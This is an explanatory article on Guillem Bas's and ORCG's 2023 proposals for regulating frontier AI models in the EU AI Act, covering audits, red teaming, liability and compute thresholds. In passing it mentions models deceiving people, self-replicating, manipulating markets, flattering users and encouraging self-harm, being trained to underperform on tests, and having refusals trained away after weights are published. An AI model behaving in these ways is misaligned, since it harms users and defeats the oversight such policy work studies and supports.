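# Guillem Bas on general-purpose AI and systemic risk in the EU AI Act negotiations

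## The dispute over foundation models and ORCG's first proposals, to June 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states sit, both had to approve the text, and their negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Much of the late bargaining concerned foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and other companies can adapt to many tasks. The model behind ChatGPT is an example. Guillem Bas, a policy researcher, argued during 2023 that the most capable of these models should form their own legal tier, with outside testing, risk management and control after release.

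Bas worked at the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), which started in February 2023 as Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. Its staff write policy proposals for Spanish-speaking countries on very large risks, including AI, pandemics and nuclear winter. Bas had studied international relations and security and was responsible for "policy transfer", according to a Meetup notice for a talk in Barcelona.

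### A law that sorted AI by use

In *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, Pingen (2023) traces the Commission's draft of 21 April 2021 to a White Paper from the year before. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones and asked for transparency in some low-risk ones. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of applications to count as high-risk (Kutterer 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). The duties fell on the provider of the finished system, much as product-safety law puts them on a manufacturer. A company that supplied just a pre-trained model only had to cooperate with that provider.

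This worked well enough for the narrow models of the time. If a hospital supplier builds a scanner on a model that classifies images, the model's use is clear and the supplier can ask its developer for whatever it needs to comply. A large language model has no fixed use. The same model can write advertising copy in one product and rank job applicants in another, and its developer may not know about either. The 2021 draft would have imposed heavy duties on the product that ranks applicants, almost none on the one that writes advertising copy, and none on the model itself.

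The Council took three positions on general-purpose AI in little more than a year. Its presidency, which rotates among national governments every six months, drafts the compromises. Slovenia's text of November 2021 left general-purpose AI out. France's text of June 2022 included it and extended some high-risk duties to it. Under the Czech presidency, ministers adopted a common negotiating position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's launch. Some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had held a consultation, assessed the impact and specified in an implementing act how they would apply, according to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). Kutterer reads the delay as a way to avoid a clash between governments, and notes that a developer could escape the rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

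### Parliament's seven duties

Parliament moved more slowly and so had time to react to ChatGPT. On 14 June 2023 its members adopted their position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, a count given in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The new Article 28b put duties on the developer of every foundation model, whatever its customers did with it. Bas, Salinas and colleagues (2024), in *The EU AI Act*, list seven. The developer would have to:

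- (a) identify, reduce and mitigate the risks it could reasonably foresee;
- (b) apply appropriate data governance;
- (c) reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and check them by methods such as model evaluation;
- (d) cut energy use, resource use and waste;
- (e) write technical documentation and instructions for use;
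- (f) run a quality management system;
- (g) register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models also had to disclose that AI had made the content, design the model so that it would not produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. All of the seven main duties except the one on energy had counterparts in the rules for high-risk systems, but Article 28b stated each in a single general sentence. Bas and colleagues judged these seven duties broadly adequate but too loosely defined. Article 28b made no distinction by size or capability, so a ten-person start-up with a modest language model would have had the same seven duties as OpenAI.

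After Parliament's vote, Parliament and the Council both had positions, so the trilogues could begin. These are closed meetings where negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a law's final text.

### The autumn of 2023

Spain held the Council presidency from July to December 2023 and so negotiated for the governments. Before the trilogue of 24 October, its officials circulated a three-tier plan, which the European AI Forum described in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). Developers of all foundation models would document their models and how they were trained, test them on benchmarks, and record the results of their own red teaming (structured attempts to find flaws by acting as an attacker would). Vetted outsiders would also red-team "very capable foundation models", which the presidency intended to define by computing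 power. The third tier covered general-purpose systems with very large numbers of registered users.

A deal briefly looked close. Parliament's negotiators gave up uniform rules for all foundation models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), and the heavier duties would have fallen mainly on a few leading developers, most of them outside Europe. On 5 November the Spanish presidency presented a draft text. Two days later it proposed that the Commission alone investigate and enforce some of the duties, with the power to demand access to a model, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The presidency now called the upper tier "high-impact" models, meaning models with well above average capabilities that could spread systemic risks down the value chain. The Commission would set the thresholds.

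Then the talks stalled. On 10 November Germany, France and Italy strongly opposed Parliament's approach, according to another law firm, Hogan Lovells. By the technical meeting of 14 November several governments, including the French and German, also opposed the Spanish tiers, the Brussels news service Agence Europe reported in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Reuters reported in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish model cards, short documents on how a model works and what its limits are. A governance body could help with guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but a sanctions system could follow if developers broke the code.

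The three governments defended this with the reasoning of the 2021 draft, that risk lies in the application of AI, so the law should regulate applications and not the technology itself. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, added that Europe could not otherwise "play in the top AI league worldwide". Rules on use are enough if a model is harmless until somebody puts it to a bad use. But if the model itself has a flaw or a dangerous ability, the problem passes to every company that builds on it, and few of those companies can inspect or repair the model. Researchers at Stanford CRFM (2023), the university's centre for research on foundation models, added that model developers often dictate the contracts, so a law that puts all duties on downstream companies burdens the weaker party. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thought an exemption for foundation models would go against the spirit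 of the Act.

Industry's main objection was the burden of compliance. In *AI Act trilogues* (2023), a position paper dated 18 October, DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry's trade association, called for a "light-touch approach" based on sharing information, cooperating and helping customers comply, and opposed treating every system without an intended purpose as high-risk. The German AI Association, in a paper for the trilogues, called the proposed duties "largely unworkable in practice" and wanted transparency and data rules that rose with the risk of the specific use. Its members feared costs that would put European companies at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. The European AI Forum, writing with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, accepted tiers in principle but objected that the Spanish plan left the duties undefined, would slow companies' entry into the market,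 and relied on computing power, which they considered a poor measure of risk. They proposed sorting models by openness instead. Developers who published their models and risk documentation would have few further duties, while closed developers would face outside red teaming and audits. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google warned against overlapping layers of obligations and asked for the tier based on user numbers to be dropped. As late as 27 November, in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a group of technology associations complained of "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions".

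These complaints were strong against Article 28b because it exempted nobody. They were weaker against a tier for a few rich developers, and Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, defended tiers partly on the ground that they would relieve smaller providers. Industry was also divided. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized companies, wanted duties on foundation models, plausibly because its members build on other companies' models. Stanford CRFM also tried to estimate the cost of compliance. Its researchers went through a proposed transparency report item by item and rated the extra cost as minimal for nearly every entry and as "some cost" for three: data sources, the data summary, and risks with their mitigations. They asked developers who called compliance expensive to say which items they meant. But they left out the cost of lawyers. Neither side estimated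 the cost of the stricter tier, whose duties worried developers most, though the researchers expected it to be small compared with the cost of building such a model.

On 1 December the member states' ambassadors took up an adjusted Spanish compromise, which France, Germany and Italy still did not support, as Agence Europe reported in *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The last trilogue opened at 3 p.m. on 6 December. Negotiators settled the rules on foundation models within the first 22 hours and agreed on the whole Act on 8 December. According to Kutterer, much of the deal's substance came from Parliament, but its tiered structure came from the Council. Agence Europe's view that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed over the codes of conduct is therefore a little too simple.

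### ORCG's report of June 2023

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in Spain* (2023) in June, before most of that dispute took place. The report has six authors, with Bas listed first. Another, Jaime Sevilla, also worked at Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

They addressed Spain because it had two opportunities that other countries lacked. It was about to host the first regulatory sandbox for the Act, a supervised trial in which companies would apply the rules before they became binding. Preparations had begun in the second half of 2022, and the government had just published a draft decree. Spain would also hold the Council presidency in what looked like the decisive months. They also counted on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies elsewhere to follow EU rules to keep European customers. But Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a former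 member of Spain's advisory council on AI, told them when consulted that a trial of a law that did not yet exist could waste time and money, since the rules might change. The presidency proved more useful than the sandbox. In their *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*, ORCG's staff later congratulated Spain on its mediation.

The authors drew on twelve interviews and a review of research and official documents. They divided the risks of AI into adversarial and structural risks. In adversarial risks, an identifiable agent does the harm. That agent may be a hostile state, a criminal or terrorist group, or an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions. A system trained to make money on the stock market, for example, might manipulate the market if its developers failed to rule out illegal means. The adversarial threats they identified were cyberattacks, the development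 of strategic technologies, and the manipulation of users. Structural risks come from large-scale deployment and have no single culprit. Among these, the authors listed lost jobs, economic inequality, amplified bias, the erosion of reliable information, and the automation of critical decisions.

The first group explains why the authors were unhappy with a law organised around uses. A model that can help someone write malware keeps that ability in any product that uses it. They made the point briefly, writing that advanced systems carry inherent risks that classification by application overlooks. Their programme was less suited to structural risks such as mass unemployment and inequality, for which they proposed little beyond scenario exercises run by ministries.

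Four of the nine recommendations concerned development: detecting frontier systems by their training compute, auditing them, red teaming them, and strengthening risk management. Three concerned the time after release: shared databases of incidents and risks, continued responsibility for the original provider, and plans for withdrawing a harmful system. The remaining two were to cover foundation models and general-purpose systems explicitly in the Act, and to create guidelines for military AI, which the Act left out.

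Four of the measures mattered most for foundation models:

**Registration.** Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations would register them at least three months before marketing them in the EU, to give authorities time for a thorough check. Markus Anderljung of the research organisation GovAI suggested the three-month period. The authors hoped developers would eventually report large training runs before starting them because, as Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research argued to them, some dangerous abilities may appear during training.

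**Outside audits.** Specialised private bodies would examine frontier models and report to AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency. They would rely mainly on model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. To prevent leaks, auditors would sign non-disclosure agreements and run the model through an interface or on the developer's hardware. The developer would pay for the audit. Charlotte Siegmann, an economist at Oxford, doubted that European regulators had the expertise to run such tests themselves, which is one argument for private auditors. Anderljung wanted several teams to search for flaws independently, since a small group of experts could miss some.

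**Red teaming.** Public bodies would organise a paid network of independent specialists, from chemists to lawyers, to look for ways to misuse a model. The proposal had a precedent in TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for simulated attacks on the financial sector.

**Liability.** Under the Commission's draft, the original provider was no longer responsible once another company substantially modified a system or changed its purpose. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales wanted the original provider to stay liable after a change of purpose, and also whenever any use posed an unacceptable risk, even if the provider's instructions forbade that use. The provider would also be liable for copies of a model that leaked because of poor security. The aim was to give developers a reason to secure their models, but the rule is severe because a developer would be liable for uses it had prohibited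 and perhaps could not have prevented.

The report is not clear enough about who would bear all this. The authors justified the cost of audits by saying that only developers of frontier models, who have a great deal of money, would pay it. Yet they recommended that all foundation-model developers take on every obligation in the report. They reasonably expected models above the compute figure to fall largely within Parliament's category of foundation models, but many foundation models were far below that figure, and the industry associations claimed to speak for the developers of these models. None of the twelve interviewees worked for a company that built such models.

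## The duties Bas proposed for frontier developers, autumn 2023

Bas wrote two texts about Parliament's draft during the trilogues. He, Claudette Salinas, Roberto Tinoco and Jaime Sevilla examined the draft for gaps in a journal paper published in 2024. He alone wrote a position paper in October 2023, which included legal wording that negotiators could have copied into the Act.

### What Parliament's draft lacked

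Bas and colleagues sorted the measures that researchers most often proposed for frontier models into reporting, assessment and control after release. They then checked Parliament's draft, chiefly Article 28b, against each group.

Bas and his co-authors found that the draft AI Act offered a basis for reporting large training runs but did not explicitly require it. Developers would have had to state in their technical documentation how much computing power and time the training took, but they would not have had to notify anyone of a large training run. Bas and his co-authors also wanted the training figures in the EU database, where regulators could find them easily.

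Bas and colleagues considered the draft's approach to assessment appropriate but undefined. Providers of high-risk systems had to put them through a conformity assessment, a set procedure for showing that a system meets the law's requirements, before selling them. Article 28b had no such procedure and mentioned model evaluation only as an example of a suitable method. A developer could therefore have skipped evaluation and argued that another method was also appropriate. Bas and colleagues feared that the duties would become "mere recommendations".

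Article 28b required little control after release beyond instructions for use. National authorities could order a dangerous system off the market, but the authors expected them to struggle if the developer had built no monitoring or safeguards. Developers also had little reason to prevent others from substantially modifying their systems, because such a modification ended the original provider's responsibility.

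To show that the measures had support, the paper cites a 2023 survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Of the 92 experts they invited, 51 responded, about half of them from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Respondents rated 50 statements about what developers of the most advanced AI should do. Of those who answered, 98% agreed with outside model audits, tests for dangerous capabilities, red teaming and risk assessment before release, and 78% supported registering large training runs with a government beforehand.

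These figures are weaker evidence for a law than they look, because the statements were about what companies should do. A person can want a company to commission audits without wanting a law that forces it to. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording raised agreement, since no statement specified who would audit, when or how. Respondents agreed less with the two statements about notifying a government, one before a training run and the other before a release. Two reviewers later assessed the survey for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research. Both rated it highly, but one asked whether most respondents already shared the same safety priorities, and thought the statements measured agreement in principle and left out the trade-offs. The survey does show that the assessment measures had more than fringe support, even among people who worked for the companies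 concerned.

### Evaluation by outsiders

Bas's position paper, *AI Act Trilogue* (2023), proposes duties for frontier models based on this diagnosis. He defined these as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. His clause on evaluation slightly changes Parliament's. Parliament listed evaluation "with the involvement of independent experts" as one possible method, while Bas required the model to undergo evaluation "conducted by independent experts". This makes evaluation compulsory and moves the work from the developer to outsiders, because a developer that tests its own product has a conflict of interest.

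The evaluators would assess a model's dangerous capabilities, meaning how able it is to cause extreme harm, and its alignment, meaning how inclined it is to do so. Bas's examples of dangerous capabilities were deceiving people and "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there. A criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only a capable model, but an accident in which the model itself causes the harm also depends on how it tends to behave.

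Bas wanted evaluation results to weigh heavily in deciding whether a company could sell a model in the EU. Evaluators would therefore have to anticipate changes after release, since a model can become more capable if somebody fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of data) or builds it into a program that acts on its own. Bas asked them to cover "all foreseeable scenarios", a demanding standard, but did not explain how they would know when they had done enough.

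He also favoured evaluations during training. A developer that found a dangerous ability could stop the training or delete the model before anyone leaked or stole it. He proposed these evaluations only as good practice because regulators would find them hard to enforce. Under his proposal, outsiders would also red-team the finished model. The leading companies already did some red teaming, but users could still get around their models' restrictions with prompts known as jailbreaks.

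### Risk management

The clause after the one on evaluation would have required developers to show, at every stage from design to deployment, that they had removed known and foreseeable risks or reduced them to an acceptable level, and to document any remaining risk. Independent experts would take part.

Bas borrowed methods from other dangerous industries, such as the "fishbone" method, in which analysts start from a possible accident and work backwards to its causes. He insisted that the assessment include catastrophic and long-term risks, which a company might otherwise treat as outside its job. The more severe or uncertain the risk, the stronger the safeguards would have to be. He pointed to responsible scaling policies, then a new idea, in which a company commits to pause development or release if a model shows specified dangerous abilities, until the company's protections are good enough.

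The clause's weak point is that it requires the remaining risk to be reasonably judged acceptable without specifying who judges or by what measure. If the developer judges, it regains much of the discretion that Bas wanted to take away. He left the required level of diligence to later standards. The paper is also inconsistent about who would have the duty, since the draft clause covers frontier models, while the explanation mentions providers of foundation models in general.

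### Release, withdrawal and liability

Bas thought no version of the Act adequately addressed the period after release. He wanted providers to release frontier models gradually, because a sudden release to everyone also gives access to people who would misuse the model, before anyone knows how it behaves in practice. Under "structured access", one of the schemes he mentioned, users send requests to the model through an interface and never receive a copy.

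The other safeguards build on that interface. The provider would check who its customers are and log the model's inputs and outputs, within the limits of data protection law. Some leading companies already kept such records for 30 to 90 days to look for misuse. If the provider found a problem, it could block a user, limit how often people use the model, switch off a feature or shut the model down. It would need to have a plan and trained staff ready, much as companies prepare for cyberattacks. Bas modelled the log duty and the corrective measures on Articles 20 and 21 of the draft, which already applied to high-risk systems.

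Bas also wanted joint and several liability, under which an injured person can claim the full damages from any of the companies responsible, and the companies then settle the shares among themselves. This would give the original developer a reason to help customers test modified versions and to stay available if something went wrong. In an op-ed on the trilogue, AlgorithmWatch similarly warned that the Council presidency's position could let providers escape responsibility through their terms of use as long as they made reasonable efforts to detect abuse. Liability is the least developed of Bas's proposals. Unlike his other main recommendations, it came without a draft clause, so he never had to settle how far a developer should answer for a change it knew nothing about.

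### An AI Office with its own legal personality

Bas preferred that the evaluators report to Parliament's proposed AI Office, an independent body with legal personality, which meant it could act in its own name. The Commission and the Council had planned an AI Board instead, which would mostly coordinate national authorities and advise. Bas expected a well-funded agency to deal with foreign governments and developers on more equal terms, which mattered because most frontier models came from outside the EU.

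The Office would set and update the thresholds that define a frontier model, assess large-scale risks itself, and bring together evaluators, companies and regulators. Developers would have to appoint compliance staff. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already required this of some companies.

In the journal paper, Bas and colleagues gave a further reason for an active Office, which was that they expected the final Act to go out of date, as the 2021 draft had. Parliament's text let the Commission amend parts of the law by delegated act, without a full new legislative process. But the delegated powers listed in the paper concerned the annexes on high-risk systems, not Article 28b, so updates for foundation models would have depended mostly on guidelines.

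### When anyone can download the model

Customer checks, logs and shutdown all depend on the model running on computers the provider controls. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and change it. Bas opposed exempting frontier models released this way, because a developer could then avoid the law by publishing the weights. Parliament and the Council already applied their rules regardless of licence, and he wanted to keep that approach.

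Little remains of the later safeguards in that case. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explain this in detail.

| Safeguard | Provider hosts the model | Weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Provider screens users | Only download sites and hosting companies can screen anyone |
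| Log monitoring | Provider sees the use | Provider sees nothing |
| Limits on use | Provider sets them | Users can remove them |
| Withdrawal | Provider switches the model off | Sites and companies can stop offering it, but existing copies still work |

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it had published the model's weights and people were downloading them more than three million times a month.

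Bas recognized that a provider can do little about a model after publishing its weights, and he argued that testing before release therefore matters more. Companies that built on the model could still report incidents to its developer, who would have to help them comply or withdraw their product. This would help with law-abiding companies but not with a criminal who had a copy of the model. His draft clause on logs and control also applied only when the provider offered the model as a service. A developer that published the weights would therefore have had fewer duties after release than one that hosted its model, and only partial liability for harm would have offset that advantage.

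Later research supports stricter testing and shows what it would require. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but once the weights are public, others can train the refusals away. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences had withstood only several hundred steps of such training when other researchers attacked them, and even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. So an evaluator has to remove the safeguards before measuring what the model can do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Tse and colleagues draw the same conclusion about testing and add that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Hostility to openness is unlikely to explain their position, because their framework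 comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights.

If that is the test, a model with dangerous knowledge fails even if it refuses harmful requests well, and Bas's rule would in effect forbid its release. The main way to pass is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Filtering the training data has worked well for some biological topics, but Casper and colleagues note that a model can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

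The duties would reduce openness at the frontier, where it may be most useful. Bas justified exempting open models below the frontier by listing the benefits of openness: outsiders can find flaws in training data, study how models work inside and build on them without depending on rich companies. But the same benefits exist at the frontier, and the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

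The added danger of one more release may also be small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Publishing another model of that level would have given an attacker little new. Bas's rule did not compare a model with those already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a reason to be wary of that comparison, since small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

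Bas's stricter rule still seems right for a model that gives real help to an attacker, because a mistaken release can't be undone, while a delayed one can still happen later. A delay also preserves much of the research benefit. With GLM-5.3, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then opened access through an interface, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. But people who want to run a model privately, or without depending on its developer, gain nothing until the weights are published. In the 2023 survey, 13.7% of the experts disagreed that companies should keep powerful models closed unless they can show that release is safe, one of the highest levels of disagreement for any statement.

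A weakness of exempting lesser models is that, as AlgorithmWatch objected, a malicious user can do a lot of harm with an average one. Casper and colleagues report, for example, that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Bas's tier was for severe risks to public safety, so harms like this one would need other rules.

### Competition and the state of auditing

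Parliament explained its vague wording in Recital 60h, part of the draft's preamble, by admitting that expertise in assessing foundation models was lacking and that outside auditing methods were still under development. Meanwhile, the industry was working out its own methods.

Bas and colleagues accepted that companies might know best how to test their models for the time being, but worried that competition would tempt them to test less. Careful testing costs money and delays a release, and each company that cuts back adds to the pressure on its rivals to do the same. Bas and colleagues proposed writing a general duty into the law at once and filling in the details later, through standards and practical experience. The EU was already doing this for high-risk systems, and they thought the mandatory assessments of those systems would help an auditing profession to grow.

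This is a good answer to the recital, because auditors are unlikely to gain much experience if nobody has to hire them. It works less well for the position paper, under which evaluation results would be crucial to whether a company could sell its model. An immature test might keep a safe model off the market or, worse, lead to official approval of a dangerous one. Bas also wanted standardised evaluations that left little to the auditor's discretion, which is impossible where the methods do not exist yet.

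Methods for outside assessment have matured slowly. More than two years later, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, including Sevilla, still describe the standards as "nascent" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Developers could still strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that used confidential information. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from limited checks that rely heavily on information from the company to audits that could rule out serious deception by it. It places the best current practice at the first level and considers the top two not yet feasible. It also calls for alternatives to audits paid for by the audited company, the funding model proposed in the ORCG report of June 2023. Despite these limits, it rejects leaving companies to check "their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries, and warns that audits could become a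 box-ticking exercise.

In September 2026 six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the plan as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). This bears on the worry about competition because it shows that competitors can accept audits without a law, at least when a government brings them together and they all commit at once. But the agreement came three years after Bas wrote, and a company that finds the audits too costly can leave a voluntary plan more easily than it can ignore a law.

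## Where to draw the line: Bas's case for a compute threshold

None of these duties could apply until somebody defined a frontier model. At the trilogue of 24 October 2023, negotiators had broadly supported an upper tier of "very capable foundation models", but were still unsure how to define it. Later that autumn, in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, Bas proposed starting with the amount of computation used to train a model.

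### A tier for a handful of developers

Besides relieving smaller providers, a separate tier would let legislators impose stricter duties on the few developers who could afford to meet them. Bas thinks the small number of companies involved could itself justify those duties.

But a tier relieves smaller developers only if the law also reduces their duties. If all seven of Parliament's duties still applied to everyone, the tier would only add work for developers above the threshold. Bas did not list which of those duties a small developer could drop.

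BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, had the opposite worry and warned of "a weak and unclear approach" on the eve of the October trilogue, as Mangin reported in *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations*. BEUC found the method for assigning duties to generative AI systems complex, and expected it to leave regulators, consumers and businesses uncertain. It also feared that only the systems of very large companies would face adequate rules. On the same day, about fifteen start-up associations complained in an open letter that the provisions on general-purpose AI were ambiguous and the duties too heavy, even though a tier was supposed to help their members.

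A published number addresses the complaint about clarity quite well. A developer can work out before training whether its model will take more than 10^24 operations, but it can hardly know whether a regulator will find the finished model "very capable". The number doesn't address BEUC's other worry, because the amount of computation that went into a chatbot makes no difference to a consumer it misleads.

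### Why computing power

Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, a correlation Bas took from work by the researcher David Owen. A regulator could therefore use compute to guess at a model's abilities before anyone tested it. Bas also thought authorities could measure, verify and trace compute more easily than most other things about a model.

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition. One way to find the total is to multiply the number of passes that data make through the network by the operations in each pass. Developers have these numbers, but an outside auditor needs to know the model's architecture to check them, and the developer may refuse to reveal it. The other way needs only facts about the hardware:

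training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × training time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that training actually uses, usually 30% to 40%. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 25,000 chips, each capable of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, at 35% utilisation. At top speed the chips would perform 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so at 35% they perform about 2.73 × 10^18. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The company would pass 10^24 FLOP after a little over four days and 10^25 after about six weeks. An auditor who knew only that utilisation was between 30% and 40% would get a total between 1.8 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That uncertainty matters only for a model close to a threshold.

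Bas wanted auditors to check for false compute figures in developers' technical documentation by examining budgets, project plans and logs of chip use, and by comparing the claimed figure with the size of the model and its training data. They could also compare it with independent estimates, such as Epoch's, which are based on public information. He suggested treating unexpectedly good results from little compute as a possible sign of dubious reporting, but that test risks flagging honest developers who have better algorithms.

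Compute is traceable because large clusters take up space and use a lot of electricity, and because few companies design advanced chips or rent out enough of them to train a frontier model. Cloud companies could check who their customers are and keep records of large training runs, which the AI Office could inspect. Bas admitted that most of this infrastructure was outside the EU, so enforcement might depend on cooperation with other governments. The United States had just issued an executive order requiring reports on large computing clusters.

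### What each line would have caught

In June 2023, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales used a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which only OpenAI's GPT-4 was then estimated to exceed. Bas's October paper suggested 10^24 and counted seven models above it. His note kept the 10^24 threshold and counted about ten models from seven organisations, though its table lists nine.

| Line | Models above it, by the note's figures |
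|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) |
| 10^24 FLOP | GPT-4, PaLM 2 (7.3 × 10^24), Claude 2 (3.9 × 10^24), Falcon 180B (2.8 × 10^24), Minerva (2.7 × 10^24), GPT-3.5 (2.6 × 10^24), PaLM (2.5 × 10^24), Megatron-Turing NLG (1.2 × 10^24), Ernie 3.0 Titan (1.0 × 10^24) |
| 10^23 FLOP | All of these and about twenty more, including BLOOM |

These figures are a good argument against starting at 10^25 in 2023. The strict duties would have applied to only one company, and would not have covered Google's PaLM 2 or Anthropic's Claude 2. The lower line would have covered both, along with less obvious candidates such as Megatron-Turing NLG and Ernie 3.0 Titan, which dated from 2021. Ernie was only 4% above the line, and a rough guess at utilisation can introduce a larger error than that. None of the seven organisations was European, so on these figures European developers would have had no extra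 duties.

Bas rejected 10^23 because it would have brought in less risky models and might have been harder to enforce. It would also have covered BLOOM, an open-source model from a large research collaboration that he thought probably could not afford the duties. So his choice of 10^24 depended partly on which developers it would cover. Neither he nor his organisation showed that dangerous abilities begin at 10^24 or 10^25. The American order used 10^26 for models in general but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its drafters thought the right figure depended on the kind of model.

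### Keeping the number out of the law

Bas wanted the Act to describe the models it meant and leave the figures to the Commission. His definition covered foundation models with "a wide range of high capabilities resulting from a resource-intensive training process". The Commission would set the benchmarks and thresholds in implementing acts, after consulting bodies such as the AI Office and the European standards committee on AI. In October he had wanted the AI Office to issue the thresholds.

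Bas expected some developments to lower the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute, and better hardware makes compute cheaper. He cited an estimate that the computing speed a dollar buys doubled every two to three years. He expected growing knowledge to raise the threshold, because once people understand the risks of existing models and how to manage them, those models need less attention and regulators can concentrate on the newest ones.

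His point about hardware is less straightforward than he made it sound. Cheaper chips do not make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable, but they let smaller companies train one. A regulator who wanted to exempt those companies would raise the threshold. Lowering it makes sense if the danger also grows with the number of people who can build such a model. Catching dangerous models and exempting small developers may therefore come to require different thresholds, even if 10^24 FLOP served both aims reasonably well in 2023.

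Leaving out the number also meant that developers would have had only words such as "high" and "resource-intensive" to go by until the Commission published its thresholds. BEUC and the start-ups disliked much the same kind of ambiguity. A provisional figure that the Commission could later change would have avoided this, and the final Act did roughly that with its threshold of 10^25.

### Other signs of a capable model

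Bas knew that compute, a measure of what goes into a model, is an imperfect guide to how the model performs. Performance on some tasks correlates poorly with compute, and on a few it gets worse as compute grows. He therefore considered other criteria a regulator could use.

Standard benchmarks, such as the knowledge test MMLU, measure abilities directly. A regulator could also count how many tasks from a database of occupations a model can do. Bas thought these two measures arguably gave the most accurate picture of a model. But benchmark results are hard to compare, models soon reach the top scores, and a developer could train its model to do badly on a test to stay out of the tier. He advised against using these measures for now, but wanted the law to allow them later.

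For finished systems, Bas considered the number of users and the system's "affordances", meaning its resources and opportunities to affect the world, such as internet access. The number of users indicates how widely an incident might spread but not how dangerous the system is, which depends partly on its affordances. Both become known only after release, so they can't be used to decide who must test a model beforehand. Bas concluded that the threshold for models should be low enough to allow for foreseeable additions.

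Some narrow systems, such as models that design drugs or search software for weaknesses, can be dangerous even though they need little compute. For these, Bas suggested testing for the specific ability and reporting on the training data, including how much of it concerned biological sequences or cyberattacks. These datasets would be hard to check because they are huge and developers may not want to share them. He also doubted that the Act was the right law for narrow systems outside its high-risk categories.

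### How compute has held up

The note cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves every 5 to 13 months. A tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings, or 17 to 43 months. At those rates, if a model took 10^25 FLOP in October 2023, a developer could match it with 10^24 FLOP sometime between March 2025 and May 2027.

More recent work by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, suggests a slightly faster saving of about sixfold a year, or tenfold in a little over 15 months. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then measured how much extra compute raised capability within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and attributed the remaining progress at the frontier to better algorithms. Three families are a small sample, and the estimates ranged from no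 saving to fiftyfold a year. The work is also not fully independent of the estimate Bas cited, since Ho contributed to both.

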